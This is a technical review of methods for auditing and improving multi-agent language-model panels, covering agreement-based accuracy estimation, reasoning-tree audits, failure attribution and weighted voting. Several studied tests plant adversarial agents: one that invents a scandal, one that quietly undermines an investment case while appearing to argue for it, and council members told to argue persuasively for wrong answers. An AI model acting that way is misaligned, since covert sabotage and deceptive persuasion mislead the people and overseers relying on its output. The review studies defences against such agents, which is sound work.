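The Dawid-Skene method estimates each agent's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the votes. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published it in 1979 for cases in which several doctors had assessed the same patients. The method starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and measures how often each agent matches them. It then recalculates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to agents that match more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can detect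 an agent that says NO too often.

A case with three agents shows where the information comes from. Suppose the questions are yes/no, the agents err independently, and each is as accurate on YES questions as on NO questions. If agents $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they agree on a share $A_{ij} = p_ip_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$ of questions, which rearranges to

$$2A_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

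Three agents give three such equations, and solving them for the first agent gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Agent 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same steps give 80% for agent 2 and 70% for agent 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method must also assume that the agents are mostly right.

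The calculation fails when agents share errors. Suppose agent 1 is still independent and right 90% of the time, but agents 2 and 3 always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. They agree with agent 1 on 66% of questions. The formula gives the pair an accuracy of 100% and agent 1 an accuracy of 66%. A vote using these estimates would follow the pair every time, even though agent 1 is more accurate.

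If all the agents share a misconception, their accuracy estimates are too high. Any two agents on the second panel in the table above agree on 82.5% of questions, so the formula puts each one's accuracy at 90%, when the true figure is 70%. More questions wouldn't correct this, because the agents would keep agreeing on the same mistakes. This helps explain why Dawid-Skene barely helped Kohli's panel.

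### Comparing arguments where they split

An audit can also examine the agents' reasoning. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* presents AgentAuditor, which looks for the point where the agents' reasoning diverges and has a model choose between the next few steps on each side.

The program cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps and adds them one by one to a tree. It merges a step with an existing one if the two are similar enough in meaning, and otherwise starts a new branch. Ten agents that make the same argument in different words end up on one branch. At each fork, the program gives the auditing model the steps that lead up to it, a few steps from each branch and the number of agents on each. The model checks the facts and arithmetic, the logic, the conditions in the question and any unstated assumptions, then picks a branch. The program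 can keep more than one branch open in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, the majority answered a question about pizza incorrectly. The auditing model rejected one branch for mixing up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another for counting Kate, whom the question didn't include. Both mistakes are easier to see when the competing steps are side by side than in a full solution.

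Models tend to favor the more popular branch, so the researchers also trained the auditor. They collected forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and rewarded the model for choosing the correct branch. The majority was right at some forks and wrong at others, so the model could not score well by always siding with the majority or always with the minority.

The tests used Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. A model that read the complete answers and picked one was slightly less accurate than the vote. AgentAuditor's gain was smaller with better agents. On grade-school word problems, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

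The next table separates questions that the majority answered correctly from those that only a minority answered correctly. A majority vote would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

| Method | Word problems, majority right | Word problems, minority right | AMC competition, majority right | AMC competition, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
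| A model that reads the complete answers | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |

AgentAuditor overturned 2.7% of correct majorities on word problems and 8.3% on AMC. Whether it fixes more errors than it introduces depends on how often the minority is correct. On word problems, it does if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The model that read complete answers would need more correct minorities than correct majorities to do the same. The AMC figures are much less certain because they match the percentages that 12 and 11 questions would produce, so the 8.3% could be a single mistake.

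AgentAuditor has nothing to compare when all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning, and it can't choose a right answer that no agent gave. The paper acknowledges both limits and warns that a structured audit may make people trust a wrong verdict more.

### Predicting when the majority is wrong

Minority Sentinel, by He and colleagues, predicts whether the lone dissenter in a debate that ended two to one is right. It relies mostly on how the agents behaved rather than on what they argued. The majority is more suspect if its agents merely endorsed each other while the dissenter held its position and kept adding new arguments.

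The debaters were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each answered alone, then took part in two rounds of discussion, reporting in each whether it had changed its position and why. The program reduces the debate to 22 measurements. Ten describe the discussion, such as the number of changed positions and the support that each side's reasoning received. Four describe the votes, and the other eight come from GPT-4o, which scores the two sides' reasoning without access to the right answer. A classifier built from many small decision trees uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the dissenter is right, and the program overturns the majority if that probability passes a threshold.

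| Method | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o corrected more wrong majority verdicts than Minority Sentinel did, but it overturned even more right ones. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. That may be part of the reason, but caution matters too. Minority Sentinel stepped in only 48 times, while GPT-4o did so 164 times.

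The results varied by subject. On grade-school word problems, all 11 interventions were right. On science and technology questions, 16 were right and 7 wrong, and on a test of pronouns there was only one intervention. He and colleagues attributed three of the nine false alarms to ambiguous questions. In the other six, a wrong dissenter held firm and sounded confident, just as a right one would.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably a little overstated. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they measured the gain on, and some datasets had only a few dozen split votes. With a single threshold for all datasets, the best possible gain was 1.1 points. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting.

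As an audit, Minority Sentinel rarely raises an alarm, and about four in five of its alarms are right. But it caught only 39 of the panel's wrong verdicts, out of about 450. In about 275 of the verdicts it missed, no agent ended with the right answer, so there was no right dissenter to find.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

After an audit finds a wrong verdict, the cause still has to be found. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for doing this automatically. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 by automatically assembled teams and 58 by Magentic-One. The figures given earlier for how early in a run mistakes occur come largely from this collection. The task is to identify the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent responsible for it.

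Three experts spent 84 hours producing the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own. Without rerunning the systems, they judged what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The labels are also doubtful for the Magentic-One runs that a content filter had cut short.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to find the mistake in the record of a run: reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the exact step. These figures understate accuracy on short runs and overstate it on long ones. Picking a step at random is right 19% of the time on the short runs of the automatically assembled teams, and no method found the right step more than 9% of the time on the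 much longer Magentic-One runs.

Finding the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step, because an agent can act many times in a run. A method can name the right agent but pick the wrong step by that agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

Later methods were roughly three times as accurate at identifying the exact step that caused a failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work backward from the failed answer to the steps that supplied its information. They also look for loops where agents repeat the same failed attempt. Their program keeps at most four suspect steps and asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, choose which parts of the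 record a model should read closely by using the handoffs between agents and the numbers and phrases that recur from step to step.

| Method and model | Right answer supplied? | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | In half the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o, short runs | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o, Magentic-One runs | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
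| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash, LongRCA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

LongRCA is a newer collection of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps each. Even when Luo and colleagues counted any guess within five steps of the labeled step as correct, only 36% of guesses were correct.

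Newer models account for only part of the progress. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the original method, which reads the whole record at once, found the exact step in 28% of the Who&When runs, while Luo and colleagues' method found it in 46%. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, the oldest of their four models, perhaps because they had developed their prompts on it.

A perfect score may not be possible on this task, since several steps can reasonably be considered the decisive error. According to *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some newer benchmarks accept more than one answer for this reason.

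### An audit that votes by confidence

*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) presents ECHO, which identifies the source of an error by a confidence-weighted vote, so the audit can make the same kind of mistake as the panel it examines.

ECHO first condenses the record of the run, keeping full detail for neighboring steps and only the main events for distant ones. Three analysts, drawn from a pool of six roles such as "conservative" and "skeptical", then study the run separately. Each names an agent and a step to blame and states its confidence. The program discards conclusions with a confidence below 0.3, adds up the confidence behind each remaining one and picks the one with the largest total. Suppose two analysts blame the planning agent at 0.45 each and the third blames the web-browsing agent at 0.95. ECHO then blames the browsing agent, by 0.95 to 0.90, even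 if the third analyst always reports high confidence.

The three analysts have different instructions and temperatures but all run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may overlook the same mistake. Using six analysts didn't help. They named the correct agent in 66.7% of cases, compared with 68.4% for three analysts, a difference that could easily be chance. The published comparisons vary the model, the number of analysts and how ECHO condenses the record, but they don't include an unweighted vote, so they can't show whether weighting votes by confidence helps.

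ECHO's one safeguard is to mark a case for further review if the analysts' confidence differs by more than 0.5 or if confident analysts reach different conclusions. In the example above, the gap is exactly 0.5, so only the second test could send the case to a person, and only if 0.45 counted as confident. Neither test would flag a case in which three confident analysts agreed on the wrong agent.

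In its original tests, ECHO named the right agent in 67% to 69% of cases and the exact step in 27% to 29%. Luo and colleagues later reran it with two 2026 models and got 40% and 44% for the exact step.

### Agents that investigate their own failure

In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) let the agents that did the work vote on what went wrong. A separate model first lists every component that could have failed, including software, equipment and people. Each agent then reviews its own part in the run, writes a report on itself and the others, and votes privately for one or more components. In the full procedure, the agents also read one another's reports and then question one another before voting.

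The researchers measured the effect of each step separately. One test used a simulated trading firm with twelve agents and one planted fault, such as an analyst who invents a scandal. The table shows how often each procedure found the fault in 102 runs per model.

| Model | One outside model reads the record | Private vote after own report | Vote after reading all reports | Vote after questioning |
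|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Reading the reports lowered accuracy by as much as 49 points. The trading data contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated later than the simulated day, and most agents mentioned it in their reports. After reading these, agents often kept the true culprit in their vote but added the analyst who had handled the odd data. That analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit. With DeepSeek, unanimous votes rose from zero to 55% of runs while accuracy fell, so agreement was a misleading sign of accuracy.

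Questioning broke up some of this agreement but didn't restore accuracy to the level of the private votes. In a second test, on a simulated rehabilitation clinic, questioning made the results worse with all three models. On 121 short Who&When runs, none of the steps made a clear difference.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave slightly more weight to agents that blamed themselves, reasoning that an agent knows its own work best. Replacing these weights with a plain count did not change any test result.

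The private vote beat the single outside model in all nine combinations of model and test, and the difference was significant in eight. In the two simulated workplaces, the vote cost 5 to 23 times as much. The comparison slightly favors the vote because the program always returned the true number of culprits, while the outside model could name any number or none. This advantage doesn't affect the comparison between private and shared votes.

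The full procedure identified one type of fault in only 3 of 51 runs. In this fault, an agent assigned to argue for an investment quietly undermined the case while appearing to make it. When an agent does its job badly but plausibly, the other agents have little to report.

### Matching the audit to the failure

No study has compared all these methods on the same set of faults. The entries below for missing pages and software defaults follow from how the methods work. The entries for shared and outvoted answers also have experimental support. The last column applies only when someone already knows the verdict was wrong.

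| Failure | Known answers | Disagreement and Dawid-Skene | Reading the debate or reasoning | Tracing blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent makes the same mistake | Finds it | Miss it, and overrate the agents | Misses it | Little help, since every agent is at fault |
| A wrong majority outvotes a right minority | Finds it | Show the split, but may favor the majority | Minority Sentinel found 22% of cases, AgentAuditor 65% to 82% | Can name the agents that erred |
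| A confident minority outweighs a right majority | Finds it | Show the split | AgentAuditor may find it; Minority Sentinel looks only for wrong majorities | Can name the agents that erred |
| One agent gives nearly the same answer every time | Finds it | Find it if the others err independently | May miss it, since each case looks normal | Little help from a single run |
| A right agent gives up its answer in discussion | Finds the wrong verdict | Find it only in the agents' first answers | Misses it if the final vote is unanimous | May find the step where it changed its mind |
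| All agents receive a document with missing pages | Finds it if seeded documents are as long | Miss it | Misses it | May find it if the record lists the pages |
| A default or tie rule changes the result | Finds it if seeded questions trigger the rule | Miss it, since the agents' answers may be fine | Misses it | May find it if the record shows the rule |
| A mistake early in a long run spoils the answer | Finds the wrong verdict, but not the step | Usually miss it if all agents build on the mistake | May find it if the agents' reasoning differs | Names the exact step in 24% to 47% of cases with the newest method |

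## Which changes make confident errors less likely to win?

Weighting each agent's vote by its measured accuracy makes it harder for a confident but unreliable agent to win. In tests on panels of similar models, this raised accuracy by about half a point to two points. It doesn't help when every agent makes the same mistake. Catching shared errors requires evidence from outside the panel, such as the result of running a program.

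### Weights from past accuracy

The Optimal Weight rule of Ai and colleagues gives each agent the log-odds weight described earlier, $\ln((K-1)\,p/(1-p))$, where $K$ is the number of options and $p$ is the agent's accuracy on past questions. The rule does not use stated confidence.

On four-option questions, an agent that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 1.95, and one that is right 40% of the time gets 0.69. Two of the weaker agents can't outvote the stronger one, even if they state a confidence of 0.99 every time.

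When the right answers are unknown, the rule can use accuracies estimated from how often the agents agree, much as the Dawid-Skene method does. One variant, OW-L, searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement. Another, OW-I, first answers each question using a different voting rule, then treats those answers as correct and counts how often each agent matches them.

Ai and colleagues tested both variants on a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, and the two reached the same accuracy on each dataset.

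| Task | Majority vote | OW-L and OW-I | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: choose the better of two replies | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU: four-option exam questions | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN: predict who will leave a health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. Four models can split two to two, and the weights then favor the stronger pair. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4o was right 73% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 72%, so accurate weights would not let either outvote the other three models.

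Adding four weaker models lowered the weighted vote's accuracy on all three tasks, for example from 73.7% to 72.4% on UltraFeedback. Extra agents cannot lower expected accuracy when the weights are correct and the errors are independent, so at least one of those conditions did not hold.

The rule raised accuracy more on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, from 17.2% to 24.8%, but three quarters of the verdicts on these questions were still wrong. Ai and colleagues also extend their theory to questions of varying difficulty, but they assume that every agent does better than guessing on every question. This assumption excludes the misleading questions that cause confident wrong verdicts.

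### Letting unreliable agents abstain

An agent can also learn from feedback that it is unreliable and abstain. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models this for yes/no questions. Each agent answers a series of practice questions, learns after each one whether it was right, and keeps a running estimate of its accuracy as a Beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters count right and wrong answers. Both counts usually start at one, which makes every accuracy equally likely at first.

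After three right answers and two wrong ones, an agent's estimate is Beta(4,3). Its confidence is the probability that its true accuracy is above one half. For whole-number parameters this has a simple form, here the chance of at most three heads in six tosses of a fair coin:

$$\frac{1+6+15+20}{64} = \frac{42}{64} \approx 0.656$$

The agent votes if the threshold is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.75. The chance that its next answer is right is 4/7, or about 57%, which is different from the figure.

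Karge proves a lower bound on the chance of a correct majority. Let $N$ agents have accuracies $p_i$, let $q_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ passes the threshold, and let there be $T-1$ practice questions before the vote. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1-\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sum_i (2p_i-1)\,q_i\right)^2}{2\sum_i \left((T-1)(2p_i-1)^2+4\right)}\right)$$

A second theorem extends Condorcet's result. The chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the panel grows if average accuracy stays at least a fixed margin above one half and every competent agent keeps some minimum chance of voting. Both theorems require independent errors, a fixed accuracy for each agent and accurate feedback on the practice questions.

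Karge's simulations include a panel of 50 agents, half of them right 75% of the time and the other half right 35% of the time. With 19 practice questions and a threshold of 0.5, about 99% of the better agents vote and 9% of the worse ones do. The majority is right about 99% of the time, compared with 73% if everyone votes. The theorem guarantees only 17% here, so its bound is far too loose to predict a panel's accuracy.

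A very strict threshold also removes good agents. At 0.99, an agent needs at least 15 right answers out of 19, and an agent with 75% accuracy manages that only 47% of the time.

Karge hasn't yet tested the method on language models, but Stan and Napoletano tried a similar filter on their three-model council. The filter counted only members whose measured accuracy was above chance. All three qualified overall, and the filter slightly lowered the council's accuracy, from 73.4% to 72.6%. When one member was told to argue for wrong answers, the filter raised accuracy from 57.3% to 75.1%.

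Abstention of this kind depends on an agent's general record. A reliable agent still votes on the one question that misleads it.

### Requiring more agreement

A stricter threshold turns some verdicts into non-answers. It can't increase the number of correct answers, but it can make the answers that remain more reliable. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) use *trust* for the share of accepted answers that are correct and *yield* for the share of questions that get an answer.

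In one test, 50 runs of Llama-3-70B worked on multiplication problems, and trust rose from 61% to 88% as the required agreement increased. In another, a panel of smaller Llama models had to extract the severity of a leaking valve from 500 sets of notes about heart patients, and trust rose from 70% to 93%.

The benefit depends on how the agents err. The table applies stricter thresholds to the two five-agent panels from the audit example, one with independent errors and one with a shared misconception. In both panels, each agent is right 70% of the time.

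| Votes required | Independent errors: yield | Independent errors: trust | Shared misconception: yield | Shared misconception: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 83.7% | 100% | 78.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 56% | 94.5% | 90% | 77.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 98.6% | 61% | 67.2% |

On the second panel, a stricter threshold makes accepted answers less reliable because it rejects correct verdicts when a few agents dissent at random but still accepts every mistake the agents share.

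Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues measure this danger by a question's "deceptiveness," the share of wrong replies among those that give either the right answer or the most popular wrong one.

### Escalating doubtful verdicts

A system should pass a verdict to a person when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If a wrong verdict costs \$100 and a reliable review costs \$5, it should do so whenever the chance of error is above 5%. Estimating that chance requires error rates measured on labeled questions. The usual warning signs are disagreement and low confidence. In Kota's prediction-market study, about half of the verdicts had neither, and nearly all of those were right.

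Letting each model decide when to escalate is less predictable. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models' own thresholds vary widely. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and two sizes of Qwen3.5 by 25. Stating the costs in the prompt and allowing extended reasoning brought the decisions close to the best possible.

Agents' reasons can provide information that their votes don't. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano judge whether to remove online posts, each with different instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression. The researchers wanted to identify the quarter of 1,000 posts on which human annotators disagreed most. Using one agent's stated confidence to identify these posts gave an AUROC of 0.61, and using the split of the votes gave 0.66. A method that also compared the wording of the agents'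 reasons reached 0.72. The researchers were particularly interested in cases where agents gave similar reasons but opposite verdicts, since these may depend on value judgments that a person should make.

However, the panel's verdict can be right even when people disagree about the post, so these results don't show how many wrong verdicts the method would catch.

Unanimous errors are still hard to detect. *DiscoUQ* (2026), a method that has a language model score the disagreement among five agents, gives every unanimous vote the same default scores, so the scores can't distinguish correct unanimous votes from wrong ones. People still need to check a random sample of unanimous votes.

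### Private first answers and separate evidence

Letting judges discuss their verdicts can remove the disagreement that escalation relies on. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether computer programs were correct. On the 291 programs with readable replies in every round, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. At least one judge dissented on two thirds of the panel's errors before discussion, but on none after three rounds.

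Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. When the judges reconsidered without seeing any other answers, unanimity rose by about 80% as much as in the full discussion. A system should therefore collect private answers and decide which cases to escalate before any judge reconsiders. The 291 programs were easier than average because unreadable replies were more common on disputed programs, so the exact figures may differ on harder cases.

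If a system does use discussion, agents need to voice their doubts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, derive a limit on how often agents can hide disagreement before discussion loses its ability to overturn a wrong majority:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and $a$ is the rate at which they accept a stated answer as their own. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.3, agents must withhold dissent less than 25% of the time. Instructing agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion.

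Agents that answer privately can still make the same mistake if they read the same evidence. Suppose a packet of sources has a 10% chance of misleading whoever reads it, and agents otherwise answer correctly. If three agents read the same packet, their majority verdict is wrong 10% of the time. If each reads an independent packet, the majority is wrong only when at least two packets mislead, which happens 2.8% of the time. If half of the misleading cases come from one false report that reaches every packet, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. Using different search engines or document collections therefore helps only to the extent that their errors have different origins.

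### Checks that can overrule the panel

Running a program can expose an error that every agent missed. Shu ran each program on a fixed fifth of its test cases and replaced one judge's vote with the result. Replacing one vote can change a seven-member panel's verdict only when the vote is 4-3. Before discussion, 8 of 2,037 substitutions changed the verdict, all from wrong to right, and after discussion none did.

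Giving the test only one vote wastes most of its value, because the judges can outvote a failure. In this benchmark, a program is correct only if it passes every test, so one failure is enough to reject it, even if all seven judges approve. Passing a fifth of the tests is weaker evidence, because the program may still fail others. A better rule would reject any program that fails a test and let the panel decide on the rest, though Shu didn't try that rule.

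A proof checker gives stronger evidence when an answer passes, because it verifies every step of a proof in a formal language. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original question. Retrieval is a weaker check, since a document can be wrong or out of date. It helps most when the system compares the answer with a source the agents didn't already use.

Many questions can't be checked mechanically, but a panel can still require evidence that an answer is right before accepting it. Sun, Xu and colleagues tested this in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, using 195 difficult cases based on 58 competition mathematics problems. Five agents with different roles examined each proposed answer, and failing to find a mistake wasn't enough for them to accept it.

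Of the answers a single judge accepted, 55.1% were correct, compared with 92.5% for the panel. The panel's accuracy by problem was only 59.8%, so the method suits tasks such as building a clean dataset, where accepting a wrong answer is worse than losing a correct one. The agents still judge the evidence themselves, so they can all accept the same flawed confirmation.

### Confidence from inside the model

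A probe that reads a model's internal activity can estimate the model's accuracy better than stated confidence. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes on two models with 14 and 8 billion parameters. On four sets of factual questions, the probes had 5 to 38 times lower calibration error than stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than stated confidence in three subject areas.

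Better calibration did little to help choose between answers. When Xi and colleagues picked the sample with the highest probe score, accuracy was nearly the same as with a majority vote. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65. The probe's scores mostly reflected whether the model could answer the question, so they are more useful for deciding which verdicts to escalate.

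Probes need access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. Xi and colleagues partly avoided this by training a model to state the probe's estimates itself. On unfamiliar question sets, this lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-14B from 0.542 to 0.113. The estimates can still be too high. In one training example, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and its confidence fell from 85 to only 66.

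*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains from using internal confidence in a vote. Each panel had seven agents, six of which ran a weaker model. Agents could adopt the answer of a more confident neighbor, and the system then chose the answer with the highest average confidence. When all agents could see one another's answers, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14% to 100% with internal confidence, on both word problems and safety questions. With stated confidence, it rose from 70% to 90% on word problems and from 26% to 30% on safety questions.

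These results are weak evidence about ordinary panels. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. A method that only identified the stronger model would have done just as well. The tests of internal confidence used Llama models and the tests of stated confidence used GPT models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the source of the confidence.

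### Reliability from the course of an argument

Stan and Napoletano estimate an agent's reliability from what it does during a discussion. Each agent can propose an answer, challenge another agent's proposal or concede to it. Their program counts which answers these moves support or reject, and ignores the wording and stated confidence. They use about 25 questions with known answers to measure how often each agent's moves point to the correct answer.

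With log-odds weights, the vote of an agent that is usually wrong counts against the answer it chooses. Suppose two agents that are right 20% of the time choose A, and one that is right 60% of the time chooses B. If they err independently, the odds are 4 × 4 × 1.5, or 24 to 1, in favor of B.

Weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting when two of the council's three members had instructions to argue persuasively for wrong answers. On yes/no claims, a majority vote was right 36.9% of the time, the basic weighted method 73.4%, and a version that also learned each agent's pattern of errors 89.2%.

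Most of the protection came from knowing each agent's record, and the discussion itself seems to have contributed little to the verdicts. Under the same attack, the basic method did better when it used only the first answers (93.3%), because the honest agent could not yet have switched to the others' answer. Without an attack, the later rounds made a net difference of only 17 verdicts in 4,500.

The method's confidence was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.016 compared with 0.160 for the majority's share of the vote. But correcting the majority's share with the same labeled questions lowered its error to 0.006 without using the argument. The weights also fail if an agent behaves well on the labeled questions and badly afterwards, or if the unreliable agent keeps changing.

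### Comparing the changes

The costs below are in addition to running the panel. No experiment has compared all the methods, so some entries are inferred from how they work.

| Change | Extra cost | Data needed | Failure addressed | Failure left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from measured accuracy | Very low once labels exist | Past questions with known answers | A weak agent that states high confidence | Shared errors |
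| Weights from agreement | Very low | Many past votes, no answers | Differences in accuracy when errors are independent | Shared errors, which also distort the weights |
| Abstention | Practice questions for every agent | Feedback on each practice answer | Agents that are usually wrong | A reliable agent misled by one question |
| Stricter agreement threshold | Fewer questions answered | Labeled questions to set the threshold | Scattered errors and close votes | Unanimous errors |
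| Escalation | Human time | Error rates at different levels of agreement and confidence | Errors with visible disagreement or doubt | Confident unanimous errors, unless people also check a random sample |
| Private first answers | None, or less than discussion | None | Right answers lost to peer influence | Errors that agents make separately |
| Separate evidence | More searches or document collections | Sources with different origins | One false or incomplete source | False reports copied across sources |
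| Tests or proof checkers | Writing and running the check | Test cases or a formal statement | Errors that every agent missed | Untested cases, or a check of the wrong question |
| Internal confidence | Training a probe | Labeled answers and access to the model | Inflated stated confidence | Choosing between answers to one question |
| Reliability from discussion moves | Running the discussion | About 25 labeled questions and stable agents | Agents that persistently argue for wrong answers | Agents whose behavior changes later |
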